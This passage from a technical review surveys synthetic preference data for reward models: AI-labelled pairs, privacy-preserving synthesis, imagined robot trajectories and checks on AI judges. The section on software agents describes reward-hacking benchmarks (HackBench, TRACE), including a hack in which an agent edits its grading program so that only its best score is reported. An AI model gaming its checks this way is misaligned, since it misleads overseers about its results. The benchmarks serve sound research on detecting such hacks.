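Marking passages or describing changes still takes human time for every example. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a smaller set of human labels to guide the labelling of 40 million preference pairs, most of them from public datasets. They trained reward models on the 26 million pairs left after curation.

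The work began with eight rounds of labelling by people and language models. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. It then searched for unlabelled pairs similar to those on which the reward model did poorly. For every mistake, it retrieved up to eight similar pairs. If the reward model was right and gave the human label a probability of *p*, the number was 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up. A probability of 0.6 led to four new pairs, and 0.9 led to one.

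Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples, and the system combined their votes. These rounds covered about a million pairs, and the rest of the process was automatic. One filter accepted existing labels that matched the best reward model's predictions and sent the others back to the language models. Another used a second reward model, trained only on human labels, as an additional check.

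In a single-round test, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human labelling raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples improved the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling without them. The full process produced an 8-billion-parameter reward model that averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

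This is direct evidence that human labels can improve a reward model, but the annotators had a lot of help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. The three sets of pairs in this comparison already differed by up to 0.6 points, so this gain may be noise. Adding a language model's notes about what the user wanted increased the gain to 1.1 points. The gain reached 3.2 points when annotators could also use search engines and AI assistants and had to follow a strict protocol. The annotators made the final decision, but a language model had helped define what they were looking for. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the AI judges in the study may have been too weak.

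### When the human data can't be shared

Human preference data may contain private conversations that a developer may not want to expose in training. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, learn preferences from such data and use them to label new examples. Their method satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. In their main example, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a small allowance.

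In this method, people supply the preferences and a language model writes only the answers. The method represents each private pair by the difference between its two answers, groups pairs with similar differences, and trains a simple reward model for each group, adding noise to protect individual records. The language model then writes five answers to each prompt from public datasets. The system picks a reward model at random, favouring those that represent more of the private data, and pairs the answers that reward model scores highest and lowest.

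The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on these synthetic pairs. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to the human-preferred reference answers 56.5% of the time. Training on the real data gave 37.0% with the same privacy protection and 38.7% without any. But the model trained on synthetic data had already reached 55.2% just by learning to imitate the chosen answers. Learning from the preferences added about one point, so most of the advantage probably came from better-written answers. On summaries, learning from the preferences added six points.

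Gao and Yang report that their method still outperforms the others when all the methods use the same prompts or the same generator. But its results depend heavily on the choice of generator. When Llama 3 8B generated the answers, private training on the real data outperformed their method for two of the three newer models they tested.

### What a fixed budget buys

The strongest evidence against relying on people concerns cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared how much human and synthetic preference data a given budget would buy. They estimated $1.30 for each human pair, based on an earlier project's payments to crowdworkers. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation. A developer with $1,000 could therefore get 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

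An 8-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic pairs. It wrote conversations or forum posts in the voice of a randomly chosen persona, then two candidate answers or summaries for each. Qwen3 32B compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority decided the label. The researchers used budgets from $100 to $1,000 for both human and synthetic data, and an additional budget of $13,000 for human data. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' outputs with reference answers.

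Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the results levelled off or got worse. For example, Olmo 3 7B's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. The researchers suspect that further examples from a single small generator added little new information. On helpfulness, the best human dataset overtook the synthetic data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000.

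Human data never caught up with synthetic data on summarisation. With 230 human pairs, Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate fell from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. In a separate comparison, synthetic pairs written around explicit criteria also outperformed a human dataset.

Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and synthetic data. They spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data. At 95%, the budget bought 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone. Banerjee and colleagues put all the pairs in one training set, while the Skywork team used human labels to find the reward model's weaknesses and improve the AI labels, so the two teams' results don't contradict each other. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data.

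The quality of the human data varied widely. Preferences in one dataset were inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on that dataset made all three models worse. In the best human helpfulness dataset, annotators compared answers from AI assistants under explicit guidelines.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of human judgment, because the human and synthetic datasets differ in who wrote the examples. The human summarisation data came from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 project, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries. Since training began by imitating the chosen answers, better writing could raise the win rate even if the preference labels were no better. When Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels on the same pairs, the resulting policies were about equally good at summarisation and helpful dialogue. Banerjee and colleagues didn't train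 a reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about which data would produce a better one.

The AI judge adds further uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, a kappa of 0.21, and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. With so few comparisons, each percentage could be off by more than ten points.

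For summaries, the researchers told the judge to put accuracy and brevity ahead of style and to ignore whether a summary captured the writer's tone. The win rates therefore measure how well each dataset serves their standard. This is a fair test if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment. But a dataset that recorded what the public wants from a summary could lose simply because the public cares about tone.

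## Must a generated trajectory be realistic?

When a person told the robot in Yang and colleagues' study to move farther from the stove, the system produced an imagined trajectory that existed only as a list of numbers. Nobody checked whether the arm could move that way, and researchers disagree about whether such a check is needed. A strict standard would require an imagined trajectory to be physically possible, to complete the task and to be better than the real trajectory it is paired with. In principle, only the last requirement is essential, because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the label and the two trajectories' rewards.

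### Trading realism for information

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, studied this question without using language models. Their system first takes random actions and learns a model of how the environment responds. It then searches for the hypothetical trajectory that maximises

usefulness + λ × ln(probability of the trajectory under the learned model).

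A user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, a reward model trains on these labels, and the search starts again. The researchers defined usefulness in several ways. Under one definition, the most useful trajectories are those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Under another, they are those that the current reward model scores highest, so that the user can correct a mistaken high score before a policy exploits it. The constant λ controls how realistic the trajectories are. When it is zero, a trajectory can jump between states that the environment doesn't connect. At the other extreme, every state has to follow from the previous one according to the learned model.

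The best setting of λ varied by task. In a navigation game, the agent trained from one corner of a square but was tested from the opposite corner, close to a trap that real training runs rarely reached. With λ at zero, the system could generate trajectories that entered the trap and get feedback on them. The resulting agent never fell in, while agents whose reward models had learned from real runs failed 75% of the time. The researchers had designed this game so that realistic trajectories should fail, so the result is more a check on the method than evidence about ordinary tasks. In a car-racing game with the same starting conditions in training and testing, trajectories that followed the learned model worked best. In a handwriting task, where the system started from examples of the digits 5 to 9 and had to recognise 0 to 4, an intermediate setting worked best.

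Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to interpret unrealistic trajectories. Their experiments didn't test this, because a program with access to the true reward simulated the user.

### Two failed attempts and an imagined success

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-SaLLM-F in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*. In this method, a language model both labels a simulated robot's attempts and writes better ones. They wanted to solve what they call query ambiguity, the difficulty of judging between two poor attempts, which is common early in training. In one pair from a button-pressing task, the arm drifts upward in the first clip and moves back and to the left in the second. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with the task's built-in reward on only 58.2% of the pairs it labelled in this task,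 and the policy stayed poor throughout training.

RL-SaLLM-F begins with an exploration period in which the arm earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The system then draws pairs of ten-step clips from the stored attempts and converts them into text, listing the positions of the robot's hand, the object and the target, and how far the gripper is open. The language model chooses the better clip, then chooses again with their order swapped. If it doesn't choose the same clip both times, the system discards the pair.

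Otherwise, the language model writes a new trajectory that starts from the same state as the preferred clip and is supposed to do better. The system checks only its length and format. The generated trajectory becomes the chosen example in a second pair, with the real clip as the rejected one. A reward model trains on both kinds of pair and rescores all the stored attempts. The policy then trains on the new scores, and the cycle repeats.

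The order-swap check removes many unreliable labels but leaves less data. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time and its mistakes in the two orders are independent. It will be right both times on 36% of pairs and wrong both times on 16%. The system would discard the other 48%, and 69% of the remaining labels would be correct. In practice, the mistakes aren't independent. The check catches a judge that always picks the first clip, because that judge contradicts itself on every pair, but it doesn't remove the mistakes of a judge that always picks the clip with larger movements, because those answers are consistent.

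The table shows how often the judge agreed with the built-in reward on pairs of real clips in four tasks, and its bottom row gives the share of pairs that the full method discarded. On the button task, the check raised label accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8%. Adding the imagined trajectories raised it to 72.3%, although the judge and its instructions stayed the same. Tu and colleagues explain that a better reward led to a better policy, whose attempts were more varied and therefore easier to compare.

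| Version | Button Press | Door Open | Door Unlock | Handle Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% | 65.2% | 71.7% | 67.7% |
| Without the order swap | 63.1% | 60.1% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| Without imagined trajectories | 64.8% | 60.6% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Training only on imagined pairs | 62.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| Pairs discarded | 36.7% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.4% |

These figures apply to the judge's labels, not to the labels constructed for imagined pairs. They may also understate the judge's ability, because the built-in reward ranks one clip higher even when the two are almost equally good.

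Across eight tasks, the policies did about as well as policies trained on labels from the built-in reward, and sometimes better, though they learned more slowly on some tasks. On two tasks, pressing a button and opening a drawer, they matched a policy trained directly on the built-in reward. Leaving out the imagined trajectories greatly reduced success. Using only the imagined pairs often led to fast early progress, then instability.

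Tu and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the instability, but the constructed label may be partly responsible. At first, almost any sensible generated trajectory is better than the robot's failed attempt. Once the policy can press the button, the generated trajectory may be no better, but the system still labels it as chosen. Also, every chosen example comes from the language model and every rejected one from the robot. A reward model could therefore fit the labels by recognising generated movements, much as it could recognise the larger model's formatting in Curci and colleagues' experiments. That shortcut would not help it fit labels on pairs of two real clips.

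### Why an impossible movement can still be useful

Tu and colleagues argue that imagined trajectories don't have to obey physical constraints because the reward depends only on the current state. The reward for a clip is the sum of the rewards for its states. Suppose the hand is 30, 29 and 28 centimetres from the button in a real clip, and 30, 5 and 0 centimetres away in an imagined one. Even if no arm could cover 25 centimetres in one step, all three positions are possible, and the reward model scores each one separately, so it can learn from this pair that positions close to the button are better. Reordering the imagined positions to 30, 0 and 5 would give the same total, so the impossible jump doesn't affect the reward.

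The argument covers impossible movements between possible states, but an imagined trajectory can also leave out states that the policy needs to learn about. If a drawer slides open while the hand stays on the other side of the table, the reward model may learn that an open drawer is good without learning to reward the hand for approaching the handle. The policy would then get little guidance until it happened to open the drawer.

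There is some evidence that the imagined trajectories were better. Their average score on the built-in reward was higher than that of the clips the language model had preferred. It was also about as high as, or higher than, that of the clips ranked higher by the built-in reward. The imagined trajectories contained no actions, so this test covered only tasks whose reward could be computed without them. An average also doesn't show how many individual labels were wrong. On the drawer task, GPT-4o wrote better trajectories and labelled pairs more accurately than GPT-4o-mini, at about 20 times the price.

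### When the imagined trajectory isn't better

In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call it "highly misleading" to assume that a generated trajectory is always preferable in complex tasks. They ran RL-SaLLM-F on three robot tasks (picking up an object, stacking a cube and inserting a peg) and found that it struggled early in training. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing good trajectories directly as numbers when each state and action has many dimensions.

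The comparison used the same language model, trajectory inputs, judging prompts and reinforcement learning algorithm for both methods. But PRIMT also combines its judges differently and adds other kinds of edits, so the gap doesn't show how much harm the "always better" label caused. A direct test would have judges relabel RL-SaLLM-F's own imagined pairs and change nothing else.

PRIMT has a language model write a program instead of a list of positions. The model first plans the steps, such as moving above a cube, lowering the hand, closing the gripper and lifting, and then turns each step into code. The system runs the code with different starting positions and settings, such as the height of the approach. The resulting movements are more coherent and physically plausible, though not necessarily successful.

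PRIMT doesn't require a generated trajectory to complete the task or beat the original, because judges later compare it with the robot's own attempts in the usual way. The generated trajectories go into the pool of stored attempts without labels before training begins. One that drops the cube halfway can still be informative when compared with an attempt that never reached the cube. If the robot does better, the judges can prefer the robot's attempt.

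The judging system combines a language model that reads the numbers with a vision-language model that looks at important frames, such as pauses and abrupt changes of direction. Each model judges a pair several times, with its two trajectories in different orders, and the majority vote decides the label. The system's confidence in the label is the average of the judge's stated confidence and the share of votes that agree. If four of five votes agree and their average stated confidence is 0.9, the system's confidence is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

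When the two judges disagree, the system weighs their judgements by their confidence and by how the trajectories differ. It gives more weight to the vision-language model when the visual difference is clear, and to the language model when the robot moves much more jerkily in one trajectory than in the other. If neither judge is confident, the system leaves the pair undecided.

On the two tasks used to test each component, removing the programmed trajectories slowed early learning but left final performance about the same. Including them also reduced the share of undecided pairs. They therefore helped mainly by giving the judges clearer comparisons while the robot was still failing. Removing the step that combines the two judges' labels did more lasting damage.

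### Which step made the difference

Even a correct label on a whole trajectory doesn't identify which steps deserve the credit. If one robot lifts a cube and another drops it, a reward model could credit the grip, the path to the cube or a harmless pause along the way. PRIMT addresses this credit assignment problem with counterfactual edits that make a good trajectory slightly worse.

Once the judges clearly prefer one trajectory, a language model looks for the steps responsible. It changes one of them, for example by closing the gripper slightly later or moving the hand a little to one side. It may smooth the two or three steps before and after, but leaves the rest unchanged. A filter rejects edits that change the numbers too much. The language-model judge then compares the edited trajectory with the original, and the system keeps the pair only if the judge rates the edited one worse.

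A language model chooses the cause of failure, makes the edit and verifies the result, and no simulator tests whether the edited movement would fail. If the model wrongly classifies a pause before gripping as a mistake, it can add a pause and then approve its own edit.

The edited trajectory also isn't a prediction of what would have happened. A gripper that closes too late may miss the cube, which would then stay on the table for the rest of the trajectory. PRIMT leaves the later steps unchanged to isolate the mistake, so the cube may still rise. If the system simulated every consequence of the mistake, the two trajectories would differ at dozens of steps, and the reward model would again have to infer which difference mattered.

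PRIMT adds an auxiliary loss to direct the reward difference to the edited step. Let r_t be the reward for step t of the original trajectory, and r′_t the reward for the same step of the edited one. H_t is 1 if the model edited that step and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary loss is

Σ H_t × ln(1 + exp(r′_t − r_t)) + Σ (1 − H_t) × (r_t − r′_t)².

The first sum is the Bradley–Terry loss on the edited steps alone, and it falls as the reward for the original steps rises relative to the reward for their edited versions. The second penalises any difference in reward at the other steps. Training minimises the ordinary preference loss plus this two-part loss multiplied by a weight.

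Suppose a model edits one step and smooths two on each side, and the mask H counts only the central step as edited. One reward model gives the original a lead of 2 points at the edited step and none elsewhere. Another spreads the same lead evenly over all five steps, at 0.4 points each. The ordinary loss is about 0.13 for both, because the total lead is the same. The auxiliary loss is also about 0.13 for the first reward model, but for the second it is 0.51 from the edited step plus 4 × 0.16 = 0.64 from its neighbours, or 1.15 in total. Adding the auxiliary loss therefore makes training favour the first reward model, which assigns the whole lead to the edited step.

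If the reward depends only on the current state and action, an unchanged step gets the same reward in both trajectories, so the second sum matters only where smoothing has changed a step. It would matter more if the reward model also took earlier steps into account, because one edit could then affect the reward for many later steps.

Removing the counterfactual edits, or keeping them but removing the auxiliary loss, substantially lowered final performance on both test tasks. The full method was competitive with training on labels from the true reward, and did better on two of the eight tasks. Wang and colleagues also used it on a real robot arm to lift and stack blocks. The edits were evidently useful even though the steps after the mistake didn't show its consequences.

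### Comparing totals instead of movements

In some fields, even collecting bad examples is dangerous. For instance, a developer can't try out reckless insulin doses to learn which ones patients dislike. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which learns a reward without acting in the environment, using imagined trajectories that contain no sequence of events.

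EARS first has two language models discuss the task. One plays a stakeholder, and the other plays a facilitator who helps turn the stakeholder's aims into measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of restrictions. The models write each feature as a short program and estimate the range of its total over a whole trajectory. For example, if strictness runs from 0 to 4 and a trajectory has 192 steps, its total lies between 0 and 768.

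In the second stage, EARS draws a total for each feature at random from its range. A trajectory might consist only of a critical-illness total of 0.5 and a strictness total of 400. A person or language model compares two such trajectories, which differ in at most two features to make the choice easier. After each answer, EARS looks for another pair on which the remaining plausible rewards disagree strongly.

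This is possible because the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If φ_t lists the feature values at step t and w lists their weights, the total reward is

Σ w · φ_t = w · Σ φ_t.

Two trajectories with the same totals get the same reward, whatever order the events happened in. Suppose the reward subtracts *c* points for each unit of critical illness and *s* for each unit of strictness. One trajectory has totals of 0.5 for illness and 400 for strictness, and the other has 1.0 and 200. Choosing the first implies that 0.5*c* + 400*s* is less than *c* + 200*s*, so *c* must be more than 400 times *s*. This gives EARS information about the trade-off even if no real policy could produce either pair of totals.

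The conclusion depends on the weighted sum describing what people want well. Someone might accept a certain trade-off while hospitals have room, but consider each additional case much worse once they are full. Comparisons between extreme, unrealistic totals could then produce the wrong weight for ordinary situations. A separate feature for hospital overflow might solve this, provided the language models include it.

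The researchers tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control, with two objectives for each. They ranked 500 real trajectories by the true reward and again by the learned one, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite rankings. If there are no ties, the two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ) / 2 of all pairs in the same order.

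In the most practical version of the test, a language model labelled the imagined pairs using a description of the objective like one a careful person might write. For the insulin objective that emphasised health risks, EARS reached an agreement of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote a reward function directly from the same description. These scores correspond to ordering about 93% and 64% of pairs correctly. The direct method's score was very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.29 over three runs. For the insulin objective that emphasised cost and the risk of death, EARS improved agreement from 0.79 to 0.89.

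On a traffic objective that balanced speed against safe distances between vehicles, EARS's agreement with the true reward was about zero, while the direct method again reached 0.27. Even with a much more detailed description based on the true reward's code, EARS reached only 0.20. When the objective was simply to maximise average speed, both methods scored at least 0.94 with the ordinary description. A method that leaves out real trajectories therefore still needs features and labels that capture the objective.

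When the true reward supplied the labels, learning from imagined feature totals required no more preferences than learning from real trajectories, and often fewer. But the true reward could score only real events, so the researchers fitted a second function to predict its rankings from feature totals, using the same 500 trajectories as in the evaluation. The labels in this experiment therefore contained information from the environment, even though EARS itself never acted in it. The experiment with language-model labels avoids this problem.

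### Why raw observations work less well

The second stage of EARS, "imagined trajectories", also depends on the features designed in the first. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the first stage and drew totals of the environment's raw observations instead, agreement with the true reward on the insulin tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one objective and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other. The method also did much worse on both pandemic objectives.

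The pandemic simulator has 312 observation variables, most of them redundant or irrelevant. That gives 48,516 ways to choose the two variables that differ in a pair, compared with ten when there are five designed features. EARS looks for pairs on which plausible rewards disagree, and they disagree most about variables whose effect on the reward is still unclear from the labels. It can therefore ask many questions about irrelevant variables. The researchers compare this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks out surprises gets stuck watching random static.

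Raw totals can also hide dangerous extremes. A patient whose blood sugar alternates between 40 and 200 has the same total as one who stays at 120. No weight on that total can distinguish the two patients, but a feature that counts time outside a safe range can. This loss of information may explain part of the drop on the insulin tasks, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of irrelevant variables.

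No people labelled the imagined pairs in these experiments, so it is still unclear whether doctors could give meaningful answers about totals that no patient could have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ranked existing trajectories without training new policies on the learned rewards.

### Editing a software agent's transcript

Transcripts of software agents are harder to edit because later observations depend on earlier commands. Suppose an agent trains a classifier three times and gets accuracies of 81%, 83% and 88%, and the grading program reports their mean, 84%. To create an example of reward hacking, an editor inserts a command that makes the program report only the best result. From then on, the program should report 88%, and any saved file or comparison that uses the score should show 88% too. If the transcript still shows 84%, a reward model could learn to penalise the contradiction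 without learning that changing the grading program was wrong.

Researchers at Meta dealt with this problem in HackBench, a test of whether models can find reward hacking by AI agents that carry out machine learning research. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) added hacks to real transcripts because agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and then in only a few ways. A language model, GLM-5.2, inserted commands for a chosen type of hack and updated only the later observations that those commands would have affected. Two other models checked whether the inserted commands were reward hacking and whether the later observations were consistent with them. People decided the cases where the two models disagreed.

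The final set has 128 transcripts with inserted hacks and 41 with natural ones. The transcripts have a median of 264 commands, and typically only one is part of a hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 score of 64.9, where 100 means finding every hacking command with no false alarms. Because this score combines natural and inserted hacks, it doesn't show whether editing made the inserted ones easier to find.

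Updating the observations makes the environment respond consistently to the hack, but the agent's later decisions may still be unrealistic. Li and colleagues kept the agent's original commands, so the edited agent carries on as if its score were still 84%. A real agent that saw its score rise to 88% might have stopped working on the classifier.

One alternative is to generate the entire transcript, as Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) did in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* for a test set called TRACE. Claude Opus 4.5 invented coding tasks and wrote complete conversations, including the user's messages and the results of tool calls. Some contained one or more of 54 kinds of reward hacking. Others were harmless but designed to look suspicious, so a detector couldn't succeed merely by recognising text from the generator.

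Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81% of them, leaving 517, of which 249 were harmless. The engineers rated realism at 2.96 out of 3 on average, which shows that experienced readers found the conversations believable. However, a believable tool result may still differ from what the command would have produced.

The strongest detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it examined conversations one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Models often missed a hack if the simulated user had accepted the agent's work. Such users are realistic, since people overlook these problems too. But adding a hack to a transcript and leaving the user's thanks in place may make the hack harder for an AI judge to recognise.

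HackBench and TRACE are test sets, and neither study trained a reward model on its transcripts. A developer could make training data by pairing an honest transcript with its hacked version, but would then need to check the preference label as well as the consistency of the edit.

### What the reward takes as input

How realistic a generated trajectory has to be depends largely on what the reward model takes as input. If the reward model uses only weighted totals, as in EARS, the order of events doesn't matter. If it scores states one at a time, as in RL-SaLLM-F, an impossible jump between two possible states does no direct harm. The same would apply to RL-VLM-F, whose reward model scores single images.

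The jump becomes a problem if the reward also depends on the robot's speed, its actions or the previous state. Labelling a trajectory with a 25-centimetre jump as chosen could teach a reward model meant to encourage smooth movement to reward jerks instead. Training on impossible movements could also leave the model inaccurate on real ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) found that learned rewards are inaccurate for transitions outside their training data.

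Many tasks depend on history, but developers can sometimes put the relevant history into the current state. In the grid game where the agent had to drop a key exactly three times, the reward model received a count of the drops. A generator could write a final state with a count of three without describing how the agent got there. For a software agent, a short list of numbers is unlikely to cover everything that matters. Whether the agent earned a high score honestly may depend on a command it ran hundreds of steps earlier. The reward model therefore needs the history, and every later result in a generated transcript has to be consistent with that history.

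## Can models check labels that models made?

Many of the methods described so far use a language model to remove bad pairs. RMBoost can send its pairs to an AI judge, PRIMT's language model checks that its own edit made a trajectory worse, and HackBench has two models review every inserted hack. These checks help only if the checking model doesn't repeat the mistake that produced the wrong label.

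If a generator corrects a figure in a summary but also removes an important warning, people may prefer the original to the version labelled as chosen. An AI judge may still approve the label, by chance or because it is biased toward the generator's style. The table shows which of these problems each kind of check can find.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same judge several times | Verdicts that vary by chance | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
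| Swapping the order of the examples | A preference for one position | A preference for length, tone or formatting |
| Adding a judge that doesn't know the criterion | Criteria that don't matter for the question | Faults that both judges overlook |
| Using judges from other model families | A preference for the generator's style | Biases that most language models share |
| Asking people who can't see the label | Labels that people disagree with | Faults that those people can't detect |

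### More votes from more judges

Asking one judge to vote several times and swapping the order of the options improved the labels for RL-SaLLM-F's robot clips. But these checks detect only inconsistent verdicts, so they miss any mistake that the judge makes every time.

Using different models should help more if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read two sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

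The value of an extra judge depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. For *k* judges,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ).

If the correlation φ is zero, nine judges count as nine votes. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so nine judges count as about 2.2 votes (9 / 4.13). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as no more than about 2.6 votes (1 / 0.391).

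The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but made independent mistakes, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated results.

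People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible minority views. But Kohli also tested the judges on preference pairs from RewardBench, where they provided only 2.0 effective votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) extended the finding to decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. Ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The data could not show whether these shared errors came from similar training, overly literal reading or conventions that the instructions left out.

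### A judge that doesn't know the criterion

Another approach is to give two judges different information. Wang and colleagues at Tencent do this in Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis (CAPS), a method intended to make pairs whose label reflects one stated criterion.

The process starts with a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes ten user questions where the criterion might apply, and several models write a total of 20 answers to each question. A criterion judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, from 1 to 10. A blind judge scores the answer's overall quality without seeing the criterion. Each judge scores every answer three times, and the system uses the median.

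CAPS then tests whether the criterion matters for the question. It treats answers with a criterion score above 7 as meeting the criterion and those below 7 as failing it, and drops those that score exactly 7. It compares the blind scores of the two groups using Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the difference between groups:

*d* = (mean blind score when met − mean blind score when not met) / pooled standard deviation.

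Suppose three answers that cite sources get blind scores of 7, 8 and 9, and three without citations get 6, 7 and 8. The means differ by 1 and the standard deviation in each group is 1, so *d* is 1. CAPS keeps questions with a *d* between 0.5 and 2.0. If the user had asked for a poem, citations would probably not raise the blind scores, and *d* would be close to zero.

The upper limit removes trivial contrasts, such as an answer in the wrong language. It also removes some statistical flukes. For example, blind scores of 7, 7 and 7 in one group and 6, 6 and 6 in the other differ by only one point, but *d* is infinite because the scores within each group don't vary. Using blind scores keeps the test from being circular, since the criterion judge would favour answers with citations whether or not the citations helped the reader.

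A question can pass this test even though some pairs of answers to it differ mainly in other ways. CAPS therefore also calculates an attribution ratio for each pair:

attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the blind gap.

Each gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and the ratio must be at least 0.6. If the criterion gap is 5 and the blind gap is 2, the ratio is 5 / 5 = 1 and the pair passes. If the criterion gap is 3 and the blind gap is 6, the ratio is 3 / 6 = 0.5 and CAPS rejects the pair, because the answers apparently differ in quality for reasons mostly unrelated to the criterion. This pair also fails a separate rule that the blind gap must be between 1 and 5.

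CAPS ranks the remaining pairs by the attribution ratio multiplied by the blind gap. This product always equals the smaller of the two gaps, so a pair ranks high only when both judges' gaps are large. Without the filters, the rejected pair would have ranked above the accepted one, with a score of 3 against 2.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the criterion explains the preference. If the answer with citations is also longer, and the blind judge gives it two extra points for its length, the gaps could still be 5 and 2. Wang and colleagues use the ratio only to rank and filter pairs, since a judge's scores can order answers but don't measure quality on an exact scale.

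One legal example shows what the criterion judge adds. A gallery lends money to a painter's unregistered studio, and the question is whether the painter must repay it personally. Both answers correctly say yes. The first cites the rule for unregistered organisations, but the second relies on a doctrine that applies only to registered companies. Both judges give the first answer a 9. The blind judge gives the second a 7, but the criterion judge gives it a 5 because that judge has the relevant law.

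### What the two judges achieved

The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, after DPO on different sets of preference pairs. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and PLawBench tests practical legal work. CAPS used 20,000 pairs on general topics for the IFBench results and about 6,000 pairs with criteria from Chinese statutes for the PLawBench results.

| Training pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
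|---|---|---|
| None | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| 35,000 human-labelled pairs | 32.33 | 44.94 |
| Random pairs from the CAPS answers | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Pairs selected by the blind judge alone | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Pairs selected by the criterion judge alone | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| CAPS, with both judges | 35.00 | 47.89 |

The 20,000 general pairs also did better than the 35,000 human-labelled ones on three other benchmarks. The largest difference was in creative writing, where CAPS scored 74.53 and the human data 58.96. But the criteria for the general pairs came from those same 35,000 human-labelled pairs, so CAPS made better use of human preferences here rather than replacing them. The new answers also came from different models, so better-written answers may explain part of the gain.

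The comparisons with a single judge are more informative because they all draw on the same pool of answers, but each result comes from one training run. The IFBench scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a test of 300 questions. If so, CAPS answered only ten more questions correctly than the version with the blind judge alone. The experiments used DPO without a separate reward model, so they are indirect evidence about reward learning.

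The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the questions and acted as both judges. Hiding the criterion from one judge gives the two different information, but they may still share the same biases. When three models from other companies replaced the blind judge on 50 pairs, they selected the same top 30% of pairs but reversed the preference in 2% to 8% of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the judges are independent. Kohli also found that models from different companies often agree on wrong answers, which is another reason for caution.

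Checking can also be expensive. In the medical version of CAPS, 5.4 million judge calls helped produce only about 2,000 pairs. The estimated total cost was $1,600 to $1,900, or 80 to 95 cents per pair, compared with the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues assumed for a human one.

### When the judge favours the generator

A language model may prefer writing that resembles its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) study judge models that score a trained model too highly because they are related to the generator, the model that wrote the training data. They call this inflation preference leakage. The judge and generator may be the same model or belong to the same family, or one may have learned from the other's outputs.

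In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, called a student, to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

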